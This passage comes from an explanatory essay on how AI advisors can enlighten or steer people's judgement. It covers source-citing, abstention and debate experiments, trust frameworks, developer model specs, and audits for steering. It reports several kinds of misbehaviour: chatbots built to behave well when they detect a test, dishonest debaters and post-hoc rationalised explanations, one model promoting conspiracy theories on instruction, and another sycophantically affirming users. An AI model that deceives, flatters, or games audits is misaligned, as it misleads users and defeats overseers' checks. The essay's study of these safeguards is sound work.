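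The second part of the test is whether the change survives when the person learns how it came about. If Ruth discovered that the advisor's owner also ran the care home, she should re-examine the advisor's reasons. She could also ask people who have never used the advisor, such as her brother, whether she has become more thoughtful or is just excusing herself. Their judgement is useful only if the advisor hasn't shaped their standards too.

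These checks work well when someone has corrected a fact, an inconsistency or a bias, but they may not help the man who used to put his friends first. He might have known all the facts and been consistent before he changed. A realist would say that he has moved either towards the truth or away from it, though he may have no way of telling which. If values depend on attitudes, he has improved if his new values match what a fully informed version of him would want. But what that version would want might depend on whether he had spent the year with an advisor that stressed the needs of strangers or one that stressed the needs of friends.

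## What would make an AI advisor more likely to enlighten than to steer?

An AI advisor is more likely to enlighten people if they can find out when it is wrong, and if its owner loses something when they find out. Researchers have tried several designs that might help, such as an advisor that asks questions, one that sometimes stays silent, and a pair of AIs that argue with each other. Each reduces some harms but not others. Outside audits and better commercial incentives could do more to prevent deliberate steering, but so far they are mostly proposals.

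### Giving reasons and asking questions

An advisor that shows its sources lets people check its answers. If a chatbot tells a woman that her pension fund charges 1.2% a year and links to the fund's list of fees, she can catch a mistake or a lie in a minute. Explanations help less dependably. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, by Nahema Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research, cites research suggesting that people often ignore complex explanations, or rely on a system too much just because it has offered one.

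An LLM's explanation of its reasoning may also be a plausible story produced afterwards. A chatbot that recommends a fund because its owner told it to could still cite low fees as the reason. A link to the actual fees is still useful in that case, but a steered advisor could link only to documents that favour its side.

Asking a question before giving an answer is meant to protect people's understanding and their ability to work without help, which suffer when they copy answers. Marchal and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Danry and colleagues in which people judged the logic of claims more accurately when an AI framed its explanation as a question. For example, if someone argues that a curfew worked because crime fell, the AI might ask whether crime also fell in towns without a curfew. The experiment's finding fits the tutoring trials, in which students generally learned more when the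 AI made them do some of the work.

Prompting users to reflect takes time, which someone with a burst pipe doesn't have. Marchal and colleagues warn that some users resent an AI that makes them work harder, and they suggest prompting reflection only if the user wants it. When a student shares notes, for instance, the AI could ask what they think of the structure instead of offering to turn the notes into an essay.

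### Saying less

AI advisors usually answer even when they are unlikely to be right. If an advisor declined to answer in those cases, people would hear fewer falsehoods and be reminded that it has limits. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how people respond to such an advisor.

In one experiment, 455 people made eight decisions about personal finance, such as which credit card to choose. Some got AI advice every time. Others learned beforehand that the AI would advise only when it judged its input useful, and for two of their decisions it displayed "No advice available." Both groups got advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the option the AI recommended.

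Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest, those whose AI had sometimes given no advice accepted its advice 53.3% of the time, compared with 38.2% for those who had always received advice. Everyone else accepted advice slightly less often if the AI had sometimes given none (68.1% compared with 73.4%), though that difference could be due to chance. The effect depended on how expert people thought they were, not on how well they did before getting advice.

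Wolczynski and colleagues think constant advice wears confident people out because they have to weigh every recommendation against their own view. Confident people did find the task less burdensome when the AI was sometimes silent. But the researchers estimate that the lighter burden raised acceptance by only about 2 percentage points, so most of the 15-point difference remains unexplained.

The AI's advice in the experiment was always sound, so accepting it could never lead to a worse choice. With a bad advisor, the same openness could do harm. The researchers also chose at random when the AI stayed silent, so the experiment can't show what happens when an AI withholds advice because it doesn't have the answer. Withholding advice for that reason requires an AI to detect when it is likely to be wrong, and current models are often overconfident.

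A milder measure is for the AI to answer but admit doubt. Wolczynski and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied less on an AI's wrong answers when it expressed uncertainty in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but...". Such phrases would soon lose their meaning if a developer attached them to every answer to avoid blame.

### Letting two AIs argue

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that two equally capable AIs could argue for opposing answers while a less capable judge, such as a person, decides which is right. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie. If so, people could get reliable answers from AIs that know far more than they do, even if one of the AIs is dishonest.

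Suppose two AIs disagree about what a council spent last year, which is the sum of 1,024 invoices. One says £4.2 million and the other £4.6 million, and a judge has no time to add up the invoices. The judge asks the first AI to split its total into two subtotals, one for each half of the invoices, and the second AI to say which subtotal is wrong. If the first AI lied about the total, at least one subtotal must also be false. They repeat this with the disputed half, and after ten rounds they disagree about a single invoice, which the judge can read.

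For this to work, the dispute has to break down into steps that the judge can check. A dispute about whether a war was just may not end in anything checkable. The honest AI must also be able to find the false step, which may be impossible if its opponent builds an argument so tangled that neither of them can locate the error. Finally, the judge's mistakes must not follow a pattern that a dishonest AI can exploit, such as preferring the more familiar-sounding answer.

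*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) reports that early experiments on debate gave mixed results. Debate helped when the debaters, whether AIs or people, could read a text that the judge couldn't see. When the debaters didn't have that advantage, judges who read a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered the question without one.

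Carro and colleagues ran a new test on little-known topics in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each human judge chose between two statements, then chose again after either reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioning a single AI that argued for one statement. The single AI's statement was false half the time. The table shows how often judges chose the true statement.

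| What happened between the two choices | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Judges read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Judges questioned a single AI | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Judges read a debate, then answered a different question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Judges read a debate, and the researchers combined their votes, weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Only the improvements in the first and last rows are too large to explain by chance. The judges in the first row began below 50%, so some of their gain could have come from doubting a wrong answer and guessing instead. Their final score was 9 points higher than that of judges who questioned a single AI, but with roughly 90 people in one group and 80 in the other, chance could easily produce that gap.

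Combining votes probably helped because, as Condorcet argued, different people make different mistakes. Groups did not become more accurate when they discussed the debate before giving a final answer. Judges who were more confident after a debate were right more often, but even those at least 85% confident were right only 75% of the time.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after an AI debate. But when a single AI argued against what people already believed, their accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. Among those who started with the mainstream scientific view, it fell from 65.5% to 52.6%.

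Debate is a poor substitute for an honest advisor. In Carro and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 chose the true statement about 85% of the time before it read any debate, so someone who simply believed it would have done far better than the human judges, who were right 57.6% of the time with debate. Debate is valuable as protection against a dishonest advisor. But if honest advisors are right 85% of the time and steered ones are always wrong, believing a single advisor would still beat debate as long as fewer than about a third of advisors were steered.

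Having another AI judge the debate might save people time, but the AI judge needs testing before anyone relies on it, because debate can make a model less accurate. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy to 90%, but lowered that of one small model, Gemma-3-4B, from 72% to 48%.

A single advisor can do something similar by presenting the strongest case against its own answer. This could help people who would otherwise get only half the evidence from a sycophantic chatbot. But a steered advisor could deliberately weaken the opposing case, which is harder to do when a rival AI writes it. Both methods can also make a settled question look open by giving the true and false answers equal space.

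### An advisor that people can prove wrong

Marchal and colleagues propose a broader framework that covers the advisor and the institutions around it. They want an advisor to meet three conditions before people trust it: it has demonstrated its competence, people can prove it wrong, and it behaves as an honest and careful person would. The framework has not been tested as a whole.

A competent advisor should pass expert-supervised tests in each field where it gives advice, not just score well on general knowledge, and it should keep its answers up to date. It should also distinguish established facts from inference, opinion and speculation. If asked about a treatment for back pain, for example, it should be able to say whether doctors disagree because the trials are too small or because they interpret good trials differently. It should also recognise when experts have reached a firm consensus,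 even when a few people loudly dispute it.

An advisor open to being proved wrong would have to state what evidence it used, how much weight it gave to conflicting evidence and what would change its conclusion. It might say that a treatment probably works, but that it would withdraw that conclusion if a larger trial found no benefit over a placebo. A patient could then look for such a trial without understanding the statistics in the earlier ones. But the stated weights may not be the ones the model used, and researchers can't yet reliably check whether they are.

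The third condition includes telling the truth, admitting what one doesn't know and revising beliefs when the evidence changes. Marchal and colleagues point out that current models don't seek the truth for its own sake. These models may check a citation because training rewarded it, but they rarely look for evidence against their conclusions.

One proposal is to supplement the advisor with records that show which person or AI produced a claim and who authorised it. This would make it harder to use a thousand chatbots to make one rumour look like a thousand independent reports. But the records would not show whether a claim is true. They would work only if most companies adopted them, and governments could use them to track who writes what.

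Marchal and colleagues also propose "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of scientific, historical and cultural information that people have checked. Libraries and universities would maintain them, and people and AIs could check new claims against them. This would help break the loop in which chatbots learn from people who learned from chatbots. However, somebody would have to decide what to include, and a mistake in a trusted collection could spread widely.

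Sanctuaries of this kind protect information, not skills. To protect skills, schools and professions would need to set aside time for people to practise without AI, as pilots practise flying by hand. The experiments in which people did worse after losing access to an AI make this a sensible precaution, but they don't show how much practice would be enough.

### What developers tell their models

AI companies now publish rules for how their models should treat people's judgement. In the constitution it wrote for Claude, Anthropic says it wants AI to help people "see more wisely and truly by their own lights", which is very close to Sutskever's hope. Anthropic accepts that people may rely on AI as they rely on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, provided their trust responds to whether the AI deserves it. If Claude would be uncomfortable revealing how it is trying to influence someone, or expects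 the person to be upset to find out, Anthropic considers that a warning sign of manipulation.

OpenAI reorganised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, around five values in October 2026 (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describes an earlier update that clarified how models should handle false premises and added a section on being clear about their limits.

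The two companies have similar aims but different approaches. OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach, which creates a difficulty when a user wants to avoid thinking. Anthropic acknowledges that helping people reason well may sometimes conflict with simply being helpful, but it leaves Claude to balance the two. It also generally lets businesses that build products on Claude change its default of political even-handedness, within limits, so users of those products may not get the balanced advisor that the constitution describes.

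Writing rules down doesn't guarantee that a model will follow them. OpenAI said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the October version of its Model Spec, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), which cites Reuters. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's tests of how well models follow the Spec. The tests are useful, but they come from the company whose models they assess. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show a model what to do in hard cases.

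Independent experiments suggest that compliance is uneven. Claude Opus 4.6 promoted conspiracy theories when researchers told it to, often with false claims, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's wish to avoid manipulation. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly resisted the same request, but the later GPT-5.5 usually affirmed whatever people had decided to give to charity. Newer models may do better, but outsiders would need to repeat such tests on each one to find out.

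### Rivals, auditors and customers

A second advisor can protect people from a steered one, but only if nobody is steering both. The investor who asked whether a fund was cheaper had an advisor with an 80% chance of being honest, and was 80% confident after it said yes. Suppose she asks a second advisor that is equally likely to be honest, and it also says yes. If the two have separate owners and make independent mistakes, she should now be 94% confident. If one company owns both, so that they are either both honest or both steered, she should be only 82% confident, even if their honest mistakes are independent. Since AI models share many of their mistakes, the second advisor would usually help less than this in both cases.

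Marchal and colleagues suggest that a person's own AI could also check what human experts tell them. It could translate a broker's jargon, look for a conflict of interest and suggest awkward questions. This would help people who can't afford a second professional opinion, as long as the AI's owner has no stake in the answer.

Outside auditors can detect steering that no single user would notice. Suppose auditors invent pairs of funds that differ only in which company sells them, and ask an advisor which to buy. An unbiased advisor would choose its owner's fund about half the time. If a biased one chose it 60% of the time, 400 questions would be enough to expose the bias, because chance would rarely move the result by more than 5 points. Detecting a bias of a single percentage point would take at least 10,000 questions, which a program could ask far more easily than a person could.

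The company could respond by making its chatbot behave well whenever it detects a test, as Volkswagen did with its cars in emissions tests, or by steering only long-standing users. Auditors would then need realistic accounts with long histories, conversations that real users had agreed to share, or legal access to the chatbot's hidden instructions. Each of these would make audits more expensive or reduce somebody's privacy.

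Honest companies also face a commercial problem, since many users prefer an AI that agrees with them. Marchal and colleagues suggest a "marketplace of epistemic models", in which people could choose between an advisor that challenges them and one that gives quick answers, for example. With independent tests and clear labels, buyers would know what they were getting. Such a market respects people's choices, but it helps only those who want to be challenged.

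A buyer who isn't the user may have better incentives. A school can pay for an AI tutor based on how well pupils perform without its help, so the company selling it earns less if the tutor flatters pupils or does their homework. Nobody pays for an adult's general understanding of the world in the same way, so improving it may require public funding or regulation.

### Building AI to improve human reasoning

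Some researchers want to build tools specifically for this purpose instead of relying on general chatbots. Lukas Finnveden argued for "AI for epistemics" in a 2024 essay published by the research organisation Forethought, and in 2025 the Future of Life Foundation ran a fellowship on AI for human reasoning. Work in this area includes tools for checking facts, making forecasts and helping groups see where they actually disagree.

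*Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) describes one version, in which AI helps large numbers of citizens deliberate. Citizens' assemblies usually have only 50 to 200 members because they need trained staff and somewhere to meet. If a town of 20,000 had to decide whether to close a school, an AI could ask each resident to think through their view before posting it, then group thousands of comments by argument and flag insults. It would not recommend whether to close the school.

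Enríquez and colleagues argue that AI should make it easier to get information but should not spare people the effort of weighing it. They want developers to judge such systems by how well informed and representative the discussion is, not by how long people stay. Much of their evidence for the benefits of deliberation comes from meetings run by people, so it is less clear that the AI version would work as well. The summaries are another weakness, because LLMs tend to under-represent minority views. For example, a summary could reduce a resident's concern about the school's only wheelchair ramp, which their child needs, to a general category about transport.

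### Is every design a kind of steering?

All these measures also influence people. A company that makes its chatbot ask questions or present opposing views has decided how its users ought to think. Answering every question directly is no more neutral, because it encourages people to rely on the answers. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made a similar point in *Nudge* (2008) about cafeterias, where somebody has to decide which food customers see first and the order affects what they eat.

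An advisor's influence is less worrying when its advice depends on the facts. An advisor that steers an investor tells her to buy a fund whether or not it is cheaper than the alternatives, while an honest one would advise against it if its fees were higher. Auditors can test for steering by changing the facts and seeing whether the advice changes too.

Anthropic's test is also useful: would users be upset to learn how a feature influences them? Another test is whether they can easily turn it off. A chatbot passes both if it openly asks a student to attempt a problem first but gives the answer when he insists. It fails if it secretly withholds the answer for his own good, even if he learns more. Marchal and colleagues would let users control most such choices but keep a few fixed limits, such as a ban on inciting violence.

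This reply is weaker for questions about values, because there may be no fact for the advice to match. Ruth's decision about her father's care showed that even an advisor's first question can favour one answer. The advisor could let her choose whether to begin with her father's fears or with her promise, which would still influence her, but she would know how.
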